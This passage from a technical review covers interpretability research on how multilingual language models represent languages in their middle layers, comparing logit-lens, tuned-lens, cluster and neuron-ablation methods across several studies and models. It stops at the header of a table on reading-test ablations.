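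Ai and colleagues also tracked consistency across layers. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it declined steadily for Arabic and Tamil names. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it recovered from the middle layers onward, then met a bottleneck in the last layer. Similar hidden states did not guarantee similar answers, and they suggest that similarity may be necessary for consistency but is not sufficient.

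Similarity in the very first layers can also be superficial. XLM-R has a vocabulary of 250,002 tokens, and a related model, XLM-V, has one of 901,629, so languages share fewer word fragments in XLM-V. XLM-R showed stronger similarity than XLM-V in the early layers, probably because of shared spelling, but in the last layers its consistency dropped while XLM-V's rose. The larger vocabulary improved overall consistency only slightly.

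Script is not the whole explanation. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) trained a probe on the English hidden states of Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer Google model, to tell whether a sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark. They then tested the probe on translated sentences about names it had not seen, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Language | Layer 4 | Layer 19 | Layer 59 |
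|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 54% | 71% | 32% |
| Swahili | 48% | 61% | 28% |
| Finnish | 34% | 55% | 26% |
| Amharic | 50% | 54% | 29% |
| Igbo | 32% | 33% | 26% |
| Yoruba | 29% | 26% | 27% |

The English probe worked much better on Amharic than on Igbo or Yoruba, even though Amharic has its own script and the other two use the Latin alphabet. Another Google model produced the translations, and the study reports no independent human check of them, so poor translations may explain some of the gap. How much the languages differ also depends on the measure. At layer 19, all twelve languages tested scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on a measure based on correlations, but between 0.50 and 0.79 on one based on fitting a rotation.

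Training data seems to matter in other models too. According to *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap in the middle layers of Aya Expanse 8B is mainly among languages with plenty of data, while other languages often cluster by region. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) probed hidden states for whether a question lies within the model's knowledge. A probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English but only 79% accurate on Khmer, even at the layer where it transferred best.

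### Is there a point of arrival?

Some measurements do level off. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) found that the similarity between translations was stable from layer 10 to layer 21 in Llama 3, and chose layers 15 to 23 for Mistral by the same criterion. One could call the start of the plateau the end of the early stage. But the plateau in Llama 3 was measured on only two language pairs, Arabic–Hebrew and Chinese–Hebrew, and it starts at a different depth in each model.

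Doshi and colleagues offer a reason to expect languages to converge gradually. They built artificial languages whose sentences are generated by a tree of rules, with the upper, more abstract rules shared between languages and the lower ones different. The best way to predict the next token is to work up the tree from the words to the abstract levels and then back down. Translations therefore become more similar level by level, and their similarity peaks in the middle. The match is never perfect, because the model needs the language-specific details again on the way down. Small transformers trained on these languages followed this pattern, and so did OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on English and Polish. The more rules two languages shared, the more similar their translations became.

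The theory also predicts that in real models, language-specific material from earlier layers should hide some of the convergence, because it stays in the residual stream. When Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer whatever they could predict linearly from the previous layer, similarity between languages increased, as the theory implies.

Different kinds of information also converge at different depths. Said and Shock computed a direction in each language that separates African from Western content. The angle between this direction and the English one generally grew with depth before shrinking, and for six of the nine African languages it was largest at layer 24. Yet for most languages, the English probe for entity type worked better at layer 19, close to that peak, than at layer 4. At layer 19, the African languages' directions were also much closer to one another (average cosine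 0.75) than to those of Danish, Finnish and Quechua (0.35).

Some models may not have an early stage that processes languages differently. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) studied models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks in every layer, and compared which sub-networks they used for Hebrew and English text. In two versions of Qwen, these differed more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Nvidia's Nemotron, the difference appeared only in the last layers.

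Tezuka and Inoue found that the centre of the English sentences also shifts across the early layers, and not in a straight line. Other languages are therefore converging with English as it moves, and the place where they meet is not simply where English started. Rebuilding words from fragments may well end within the first third of the model, at least for English. Convergence between languages instead has a broad peak, and its height and its depth in the model depend on the language, the model and the information measured.

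## Reading middle layers as words: the evidence for an English-like stage

Similar hidden states for a sentence and its translation suggest that languages converge inside a model, but not that they converge on English. The evidence for English comes mostly from the logit lens, which turns a middle-layer state into likely next words so that researchers can check what language they are in. Wendler and colleagues did the original experiment, and later studies extended it to whole sentences and to models with other training mixes.

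### Three kinds of prompt

Wendler and colleagues wrote three types of prompt, each with only one sensible next word:

- **Translation.** The "fleur" prompt, with its pairs of French and Chinese words, belongs to this type.
- **Repetition.** The layout is the same, but the second word in each pair is a copy of the first.
- **Cloze.** After two solved examples, the model has to supply the missing word in a short description, such as "ball" for a thing people use to play soccer.

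The repetition and cloze prompts covered 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. All the Chinese words were single tokens, as were 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. For words with several tokens, Wendler and colleagues summed the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. They also dropped words that start with the same token as their English translation, such as "photographier".

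They tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To measure how undecided each layer was, they computed the entropy of the lens's predictions,

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

which is zero when one token has all the probability and about 15 bits when all 32,000 tokens are equally likely. On the Chinese translation and cloze prompts, entropy was around 14 bits in the first half of the layers, and neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and entropy collapsed. The Chinese word gained slowly, overtook the English one and shot up in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama 2 followed this pattern, and Mistral 7B did too.

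In the translation tests, the source word had zero probability at every layer, so the lens's output was not just copied from the prompt, which contained no English.

With the repetition prompts, the English word's probability still rose first in most languages, even though the task only requires copying, but the effect was weaker. In Chinese, the correct word rose alongside the English one or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English shrinks when a language has its own single-token words, but their test on Estonian makes this doubtful. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when Llama 2 7B copied Estonian words, they overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese words did. When the model translated into Estonian, English came first. So the English-like phase depends partly on the task.

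### Token energy and the concept space

Wendler and colleagues prefer a concept space to a literal detour through English largely because of a geometric measurement.

The lens scores each token t by multiplying the hidden state h with that token's output vector u(t), a row of the unembedding matrix. Any part of h at right angles to all the output vectors is invisible to the lens, although later layers can still use it. **Token energy**, E, measures how much of the state is visible:

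E(h)² = [average over t of cos²(h, u(t))] / [average over s and t of cos²(u(s), u(t))]

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and every output vector. The denominator is the same average between the output vectors themselves. A state at right angles to every output vector has an energy of 0, and a state that is as close to them, on average, as they are to each other has an energy of 1.

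When Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, energy stayed around 0.2 until layer 70 and then climbed to 0.3, just as Chinese replaced English. The formula gives the square of E, so an energy of 0.2 means the average squared cosine was 4% of its typical value between output vectors.

Energy did not rise when English became the leading language at about layer 41. If the model had settled on "flower" the way it later settles on 花, we would expect energy to rise at that point too. Wendler and colleagues infer that the middle states contain mostly information other than the English word.

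This is a good argument against the idea that the model finishes an English answer halfway through and then starts again, but it's weaker against the idea that English plays some role. Token energy doesn't measure what the invisible part of the state contains, and the small visible part might still affect later layers.

### Content words and function words

Chatbots rarely give single-word answers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* applied the lens while four models wrote whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Aya 23 officially covers 23 languages, Llama 3.1 covers eight, Mixtral covers five and Gemma 2 covers only English.

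In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but it showed no English equivalent for *du* or *le*. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("to grow"), so the model may have been preparing the word.

To count such cases, the researchers had each model write 720 sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared every word with the English words that the lens had found, and accepted exact translations and close synonyms. These are the shares of written words with an English match:

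| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Nouns and verbs often had an English match. In Aya and Llama, prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did.

The percentages probably overstate how often English appears, because words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, count as English. The study also looked only for English, so it doesn't show how often German words, for example, would have appeared while the model was producing a Dutch sentence. The lens also sometimes produces words with no apparent connection to the text. While Llama wrote a harmless Dutch sentence about shopping with friends, the lens showed sexually explicit Dutch words.

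The paper suggests that models show less English if they are more multilingual or larger. Size is a poor explanation, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and shows less English. Multilingual training explains the order of the models better, but not the differences between languages within each model. Dutch has the lowest share of English in Llama, although it isn't one of Llama's official languages, and the highest in Aya, although it is one of Aya's. Tokenization doesn't explain the results either. Gemma splits Mandarin words into the fewest tokens, 1.41 on average compared with 3.52 for Mixtral, but still shows slightly more English than Mixtral.

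The result for function words is consistent with the model choosing content in an English-leaning space and handling grammar in the output language, but it may not hold everywhere. *Language Defaults Before Content* measured the total probability of English function words while a model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. This probability rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The two results are hard to compare because the Nynorsk prompts contained English, and the measure counts function words whether or not they match the word the model goes on to write.

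### Steering with English vectors

The lens cannot show whether the English words affect the answer, so *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* also tested an intervention. For 72 target words, such as "animal", the researchers computed a topic vector in each of five languages by contrasting sentences that contained the word with other sentences. While a model continued an open-ended prompt like "They adopted a", they added a topic vector and a second vector for the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared and the sentence remained coherent.

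English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. If the space were language-neutral, vectors from all five languages should work about equally well. This is stronger evidence of an English bias than the semantic hub study provided, since that study compared English only with the language of the text and mostly found no difference.

But the English vectors may simply have been of higher quality. All four models are strongest in English and split English words into fewer tokens, so ten English sentences about animals probably yield a cleaner direction than ten Dutch ones. The English vectors would then work better even in a space that favored no language. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which fits this explanation as well as the paper's own.

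A further experiment blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages:

h = α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English)

The prompts asked for capital cities. For most models, accuracy on the blended states lay between the accuracies for the two languages, and blending mainly changed the language of the answer. When one of the two languages was English, the models tended to answer in English. So the models seem to represent a fact in much the same way in both languages, and to represent the language partly separately.

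The paper says its conclusion challenges Wendler and colleagues, who consider the concept space universal. But both place the middle states closest to English, so they disagree less than this suggests. As one way to reconcile the two views, the paper suggests that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when generating text.

### Changing the training mix

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training data, it should be weaker in models trained on a different mix of languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* repeated the three kinds of prompt on Llama 2 7B, Aya 23 8B and Apertus 8B, in order of increasing multilingual ability. When translating between two languages other than English, Llama 2 often gave the English word a high probability. Aya did this less, and Apertus least. These results come from the lens, and other probes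 can give different results for the same model. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended their earlier Japanese study to four languages. For each one, they compared an English-centric model with continued training in that language to a model trained on a broader mix from the start:

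| Language | Continued training | Mixed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow 13B (90% Japanese) | LLM-jp-3 13B (49% Japanese, 46% English) |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 13B (100% Chinese) | Baichuan2 13B (shares not published) |
| French | Claire-Mistral 7B (100% French) | Lucie 7B (32% French, 33% English) |
| Arabic | SambaLingo 7B (75% Arabic) | Jais 6.7B (29% Arabic, 59% English) |

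The percentages in the middle column cover only the continued training. On cloze prompts in the model's special language, that language appeared early in the models with continued training, but most still relied mainly on English. The models in the right-hand column used mostly their special language and very little English. Lucie was an exception, probably because some of the English test words are also French words.

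Jais is the most surprising case, because it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic and is still among the models that used little English in their middle layers. A language therefore doesn't need to make up most of the training data to dominate the middle layers. However, Arabic answers had low probabilities overall, and nobody manually checked GPT-4's translations of the Arabic test words.

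In translation tasks, the mixed models showed what Zhong and colleagues call a "probabilistic cascade". The lens first showed whichever of the model's main languages is closer to the source, then the one closer to the target, and finally the target itself. When LLM-jp translates from Chinese to French, the order would be Japanese, English, French. Swallow tended to mix Japanese and English instead.

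The Japanese stage in such tests may partly come from shared characters. Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese, but the two words can still share a character. "Music" is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese. They multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the word's probability, so a model about to write 音 for the Chinese word also raises the score of the Japanese one. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applied the lens to newer reasoning models, avoided this problem by distinguishing only between English and non-English tokens.

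Zhao and colleagues used a cruder version of the lens, decoding each layer's hidden states into tokens and running automatic language detection on them. In ordinary English-centric models, the tokens were non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle and non-English again at the end, which is the pattern that inspired MWork. The same method showed that Chinese Llama's middle layers decode mostly into Chinese.

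This seems to mirror the English result, but Zhong and colleagues found a mixture of Chinese and English in the Chinese version of Llama 2 they tested. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and their measures differed. Zhao and colleagues counted every decoded token, while Zhong and colleagues tracked only the correct answer in each language. Chinese Llama's developers had also added Chinese tokens to its vocabulary, so the lens can produce Chinese in more ways.

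### When the middle layers favour an American answer

The English bias sometimes affects the answer itself, as well as its wording. In their first study, Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when the school year starts in the United States, and only layers near the end favoured April, the correct answer. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's layers.

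The 2025 study expanded this into a test of 49 questions about "our country" that left the country unnamed. When prompted in Japanese, Llama 2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers. When asked for the official language of "our country", it had "Japanese" as a candidate before it answered "English", in Japanese. The Japanese-centred models leaned towards the Japanese answer from earlier layers. When the prompt was in English, all three models favoured the American answer.

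A language-neutral space could also produce this result, so it does not prove that Llama 2 works in English. Most of Llama 2's training text is in English and presumably mentions American schools more than Japanese ones. "September" could therefore be the strongest association with the start of a school year even if the space were not tied to any language.

### Testing the three readings

These results fit the English-word reading worst. A model that translated through English words should need words like "of" and "the" as well as "lake", and a mixed model should use one pivot language throughout, but the dominant language in LLM-jp varies with the prompt. If each prompt could have its own pivot, the reading would predict much the same results as the biased-space reading. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* adds that models sometimes do better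 in other languages than in English, which would be strange if they worked in English internally.

The biased-space reading fits the evidence better, because English becomes less dominant as models become more multilingual, and the favoured language changes with the source and target languages. However, this reading doesn't specify how strong the bias should be, and Jais and the Dutch results suggest that its strength doesn't depend only on each language's share of the training data.

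The lens results do not rule out the neutral-space reading. Wendler and colleagues illustrate their account with a simplified three-dimensional model, in which one axis represents language and another represents the concept of sweetness. English output vectors extend further along the concept axis than Chinese ones, so a middle state that encodes only sweetness, and no language, scores higher for the English word. In this illustration, the bias comes from the output vectors, not the middle state. The lens measures only how well a state matches each output vector, so it cannot distinguish this case from one in which the middle state itself leans towards English.

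Measurements that bypass the output vectors are therefore more informative, but so far they are inconclusive. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that widely used languages are consistently more similar to English inside the model than rarer languages are, and took this as a sign of an English-centred pathway. But French and German might be just as similar to each other as they are to English, in which case English would be one member of a cluster and not its centre.

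The steering test comes closest to an answer, and using a mixed model such as LLM-jp could remove its main weakness. Researchers could steer the model's French and Chinese text with English vectors, then with Japanese ones. If one set of vectors were simply cleaner, it should work better for both languages. If English vectors worked better for French and Japanese vectors worked better for Chinese, the difference would be hard to explain without a biased space.

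## Why different probes report different internal languages

Researchers can only estimate which language a model's middle layers are using (the **latent language**). They can check a probe for parts of speech against labels written by linguists, but hidden states come with no labels for language, and a given state may not be in any language.

A probe for latent language takes a hidden state h and a list of candidate languages, and gives each language k a share q(k). The shares add up to one, so some language always ranks first. If the logit lens gives the English word for the answer a probability of 0.003 and the French word 0.001, English gets a share of 75%, even though 99.6% of the probability is on other tokens.

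In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut applied several probes to the same hidden states to see which results depend on the model and which on the probe.

### Decoding words

When the answer is known in every candidate language, a decoding probe adds up the lens's probabilities:

s(k) = Σ p(t), over all tokens t that can begin the answer in language k

q(k) = s(k) / Σ s(j), over all candidate languages j

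For ordinary text, which has no single correct next word, Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from the middle layers and ran them through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages.

The probabilities can come from the logit lens or from the **tuned lens**, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It adjusts the hidden state before applying the output step (the final rescaling is again left out):

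p = softmax(U (A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

Each layer has its own matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ). Belrose and colleagues trained these, with the model itself frozen, to minimise the divergence from the model's final prediction P,

D = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / p(t)]

which is zero when the middle-layer reading and the final prediction are identical.

The logit lens needed correcting because its output was misleading in several models. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model, it favoured some tokens so strongly that its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model were only 0.0068 bits apart. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. This can mislead anyone trying to identify a model's internal language, because a lens that repeats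 the last word of a French prompt will show French whatever the model is doing.

### Comparing clusters

The other kind of probe ignores the vocabulary. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected hidden states for the same 100 sentences in each of nine languages. At each layer, they compressed the states with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most, and kept enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's compressed states, with mean μ(k) and covariance C(k). Together these form a Gaussian mixture model, and the share of language k for a compressed state h′ is

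q(k) = N(h′; μ(k), C(k)) / Σ N(h′; μ(j), C(j))

where N is the height of the distribution at h′ and the sum runs over all candidate languages. A state gets a high French share if it lies where states from French text usually lie.

Shani and Basirat tested mGPT and a small BLOOM model and found little sign of a dominant language. In the middle layers, a typical language, including English, received a share of about 0.1 on text in the other languages. Hindi received the highest share, up to 0.20 in mGPT. The tokens that fell most clearly into another language's cluster were mostly punctuation and names. Between English and French, the nouns among these tokens were mostly cognates and loanwords, such as "club".

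The score of 0.1 is weaker evidence against an English-like stage than it looks. A probe that could not tell nine languages apart would give each a share of 1/9, or about 0.11, so the score may only mean that the compressed states contained little information about language. BLOOM's training text was also only about 30% English, so even the biased-space reading would predict a weak bias in BLOOM.

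### One state, two languages

A toy example shows how the two kinds of probe can disagree about the same state. Take a French prompt whose next word should be *fleur*, and pretend that its hidden state has three numbers instead of thousands:

h = (2, 4, 0)

The first number tracks the language of the prompt. It averages 2 for French text and −2 for English, with a standard deviation of 1. The second represents the idea of a flower. The third raises the scores of French words and is still zero in this middle layer. The output vectors are (0, 1.5, 0) for "flower" and (0, 1, 1) for *fleur*.

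If the two clusters differ only in the first number, the state is at the French centre and four standard deviations from the English one, so the French share is 1 / (1 + e^−8), or 99.97%. The logit lens multiplies the same state by the output vectors, which gives "flower" a score of 6 and *fleur* a score of 4. Between these two words, "flower" has a share of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%.

Both readings are correct. The state resembles other states from French text, and the output step, applied at this layer, would favour the English word. These results are compatible because the output vectors give no weight to the first number. Later layers can still use that number. A layer that doubled the first number and added it to the third would change the state to (2, 4, 4), raise the score of *fleur* to 8, and make the model answer in French.

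A tuned lens could learn to take the same step. If states with a high first number usually end in French words, training will push A(ℓ) to move that number into the third position. The tuned lens would then give *fleur* a share of 88% at a layer where the logit lens gives "flower" 88%. This would correctly predict the model's output but hide that the English word was ahead at that layer.

### What the comparison found

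Bayazit and colleagues tested up to 12 models and 27 languages. Developers had not fully disclosed the training data mixes, so the researchers ranked the models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a multilingual question-answering test. Llama 2 7B scored 27.7%, OLMo 2 7B 33.8%, Aya 23 8B 40.1% and Apertus 8B 53.1%.

The main comparison used INCLUDE questions in ten non-English languages and hidden states from around the middle of each question. The raw logit lens gave English far more weight than the other probes did, and more than it had in tests with known answers, where only the listed translations count. The tuned lens and the cluster probe both favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the cluster probe was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, especially between half and three quarters of the way through the layers.

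The cluster probe also gave a different picture for each model:

| Model | How strongly one language leads | When the leader is not the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Drops near the start, recovers from the middle on | English or another language |
| Aya 23 8B | Drops near the start, recovers from the middle on | English, for a limited stretch of layers |
| Apertus 8B | Low until a late rise | Almost never English |
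| OLMo 2 7B | High in nearly every layer | Rarely happens with confidence |

OLMo 2 fits a staged account poorly. It is centred on English, yet by this measure its languages stay apart through nearly the whole network, with no clear mixing phase in the middle. Apertus has a long mixing phase, but without English. The decoding probes' results generally changed much later in the network than the cluster probe's, so stage boundaries drawn from these curves fall at different depths depending on the probe.

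The subject of the questions made little difference, with similarly shaped curves for science, social science and the humanities. Adding candidate languages generally lowered the leading language's share and made the leader less likely to be the prompt's language, as one would expect.

OLMo 2 and Apertus have public checkpoints from training, so Bayazit and colleagues could also track the probes' results from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo 2, the cluster probe showed a clear leading language from the first checkpoint, while the decoding probe's results took the first 20–30% of training to settle. The decoding probe also fairly often showed a leading language other than the prompt's, and this slowly became more common. In Apertus, both probes' results changed abruptly between 20% and 40% of training, after which the leading language had a share of about 0.9 in the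 late layers. The two probes seldom gave the same leading language throughout training, least of all in Apertus, even though Apertus was one of the models where their average shares looked most alike on the INCLUDE questions. Averages over many prompts can match even when the probes give different leading languages for most individual prompts.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, often uses less multilingual data than the original training, so Bayazit and colleagues expected it to push the estimates towards English. It shifted them only slightly, and its effects were much smaller than the differences between checkpoints.

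### Why the other probes cannot overrule the logit lens

Two of the three probes favour the prompt's language, but this doesn't show that the raw lens is wrong about English, because the tuned lens is trained to turn every state, even an English-like one, into the final non-English prediction. Wendler and colleagues refused to use it because this training would "optimize away" the detour they were looking for. If a tuned lens shows French in the middle of a model, that is good evidence that the state already contains enough information to predict a French word, but little evidence about whether an English-like phase comes first.

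Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude models. When a prompt required an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the output instead of that step. They found it less useful than the plain logit lens, even though the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces A(ℓ) with a matrix J(ℓ) that measures how small changes to a state at layer ℓ affect the final states, averaged over a thousand prompts. It is therefore not trained to match the final prediction.

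The Jacobian lens still depends on the text used to compute the average. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, computed one version from English text and another from Chinese text. They gave Qwen3.5 9B a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom and applied both versions to the same state at layer 26. The English version produced "London" and the Chinese version produced 伦敦. In Ministral 3 8B, the two versions disagreed on the top token for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while versions computed from different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10%. Lenses closely related to the tuned lens had the same problem.

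Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on equal amounts of text in 27 languages. Lenses trained only on English text might have favoured the prompt's language less. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't trained on any text, but its output step still reflects the model's own training data, which is often mostly English.

The cluster probe's weak point is the compression step. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined this step in 21 models. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two directions account for 98% of the variance at the layer where languages seem most mixed, so the probe keeps those two and discards the rest, which can number more than 5,000. A simple classifier trained to identify the language did no better than chance on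 the directions the probe kept, but was 96–99% accurate on those it discarded. Languages may therefore appear to share a space only because the probe has removed the information that distinguishes them.

The method can also miss sharing that exists. XGLM 4.5B, a multilingual model, had the same near-zero sharing score as OPT 6.7B, which was trained mostly on English. But after fine-tuning on English examples, XGLM averaged 0.55 in other languages and OPT averaged 0.41. A measure based on each state's nearest neighbours, without the compression, predicted this transfer from English far better.

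Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% rule. Their results for Apertus and OLMo 2 may partly reflect how many directions the compression kept in each model, and Holmström and colleagues tested neither model. The comparison is also limited because nearly all the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the Gaussian mixture was the only cluster method, and there was no causal test of whether the model uses what a probe finds. Bayazit and colleagues say they can document the disagreement but not settle which probe, if any, is right.

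### What logit-lens curves can still support

The lens remains good evidence about a state's meaning but is weaker evidence about its language. When "flower" ranks above tens of thousands of other tokens on a prompt that contains no English, the state must contain information about flowers. He and colleagues broke the output vectors down into shared features and examined cases where their English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens. In 44% of these cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral, the same feature contributed most to both tokens, so the lenses picked up the same concept and differed only in the word for it, as with "London" and 伦敦.

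Comparisons between models are also reasonable if the prompts and procedure stay the same. The decline in English from Llama 2 to Aya 23 to Apertus is a real difference in what the output step can decode from the models' states, though it may come from the output vectors rather than the states themselves. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* makes this kind of comparison and calls the results suggestive rather than causal.

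The curves are more reliable in later layers, where states are closer to the format that the output step takes as input. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers. The same restriction would make a staged account hard to test, because in a 32-layer model it leaves out most of the middle stage.

The curves are most useful for timing, provided that another method confirms it. *Language Defaults Before Content* found with both the lens and activation patching that an English default starts at layer 16. Without such a check, the point where English rises on a curve shows only when an English word becomes readable.

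## Switching off language-specific neurons to test each stage

Zhao and colleagues switched off small sets of neurons in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B and measured which abilities got worse, to find out which layers do which job. These ablations are the main evidence for MWork, and they depend on how the researchers decide which neurons belong to a language.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

Their detection method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), needs only ordinary text in each language. For a neuron N and a document c, importance is the change in the layer's output when one sets the neuron to zero:

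Imp(N | c) = ‖T₋N(h) − T(h)‖

Here h is the input to the layer, T is the layer's computation, T₋N is the same computation without the neuron, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron counts as specific to a language if Imp(N | c) is at least ε, a fixed threshold, for every document in that language's corpus. The corpora are web text, with 20,000 documents for Chinese and 180,000 for English.

This definition involves no comparison between languages, so a neuron that matters for every Chinese document may matter just as much for every English one and be on both lists.

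Testing each neuron separately would be very slow, so PLND scores all the neurons in a block at once. In a feed-forward block, let z(k) be the value of unit k and w(k) the vector it adds to the output when its value is 1. Setting the unit to zero removes exactly z(k) w(k), so at a single token position

Imp(k | c) = |z(k)| ‖w(k)‖

One normal pass through the layer supplies z(k) for every unit.

Attention needs an approximation. An attention block computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, which form the rows of two matrices, Q and K. The softmax of QKᵀ/√d, where d is the length of these vectors, determines how much each position takes from the others. Setting column k of the query weights to zero lowers QKᵀ by Δ(k), the product of column k of Q and column k of K (transposed). This gives

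Imp(k | c) ≈ ‖softmax((QKᵀ − Δ(k))/√d) − softmax(QKᵀ/√d)‖

The same calculation works for the key weights. It measures how much the attention weights change, which is not quite the same as how much the layer's output changes. If attention shifts between two tokens that carry the same information, the neuron scores as important even though the output hardly changes.

### Selecting neurons by how often they are active

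Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most widely used alternative, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It covers only feed-forward units. For each unit, p(k) is the share of tokens in language k for which its activation is above zero, estimated from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. The score is the entropy of these shares after rescaling them to add up to one:

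p′(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j)

LAPE = −Σ p′(k) log p′(k)

Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of units with the lowest scores. They also require a unit to be active often enough in at least one language, which for Llama 2 70B means on more than 51.5% of tokens.

Suppose one unit is active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Its LAPE score is 0.47. A second unit, active on 90% of tokens in all seven languages, gets the maximum score of 1.95. LAPE selects only the first unit, even if that unit adds almost nothing to the residual stream. PLND could select the second unit for French if it has a large effect on every French document.

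*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a unit shared by a few languages also counts as specific to each of them if its LAPE score is low enough. In Llama 2 70B, about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

Of the roughly 23,000 language-specific neurons that Tang and colleagues found in Llama 2 70B, about 7,000 were in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. This distribution supports the broad outline of a staged account, because LAPE, the method used to select the neurons, does not take depth into account. It fits the proposed boundaries less well, because the early concentration ends by layer 5, while the input space that Wendler and colleagues describe in the same model extends to layer 40.

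Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, studied a Mistral model fine-tuned for mathematics and added a category for neurons shared by some languages but not all. They found that neurons active in every language were most common in the last layer, where one would expect language-specific neurons under MWork. They therefore split the final stage into two, in which the model first moves towards the output language and then chooses from a vocabulary that all languages share.

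### Losing the ability to summarise

Zhao and colleagues first switched off a language's PLND neurons in all layers, about 0.13% of all neurons, and had the models summarise news articles from XLSum, a multilingual dataset. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Vicuna's average score across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed neither average by more than 0.1.

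The detected neurons are clearly important, but random neurons are a weak control because PLND selects neurons for their large effects, while most random neurons presumably have small ones. The test also left out English, so it cannot show whether the models lost one language or the ability to write at all.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It selects feed-forward units whose activations in one language overlap little with those in the others, then replaces their activations with the average for the other languages instead of setting them to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the prediction error on the target language by 1.198 on average. Moving random units in the same layers by equally large amounts, relative to each unit's normal variation, raised the error by only 0.013, so in this case at least,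 the damage depended on which neurons were changed.

### The reading test

To test the stages separately, Zhao and colleagues switched off neurons in one group of layers at a time. In each run they disabled the neurons of one language, such as German, and tested the model in German and in English. Their score is

Δ = change in English − change in the other language

A high score means that the other language suffered and English did not.

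For reading they used XQuAD in German, Chinese and Spanish. Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match its own baselines, so the table recomputes them for Vicuna:

| Neurons switched off | English | Other languages | Change in English | Change in others | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
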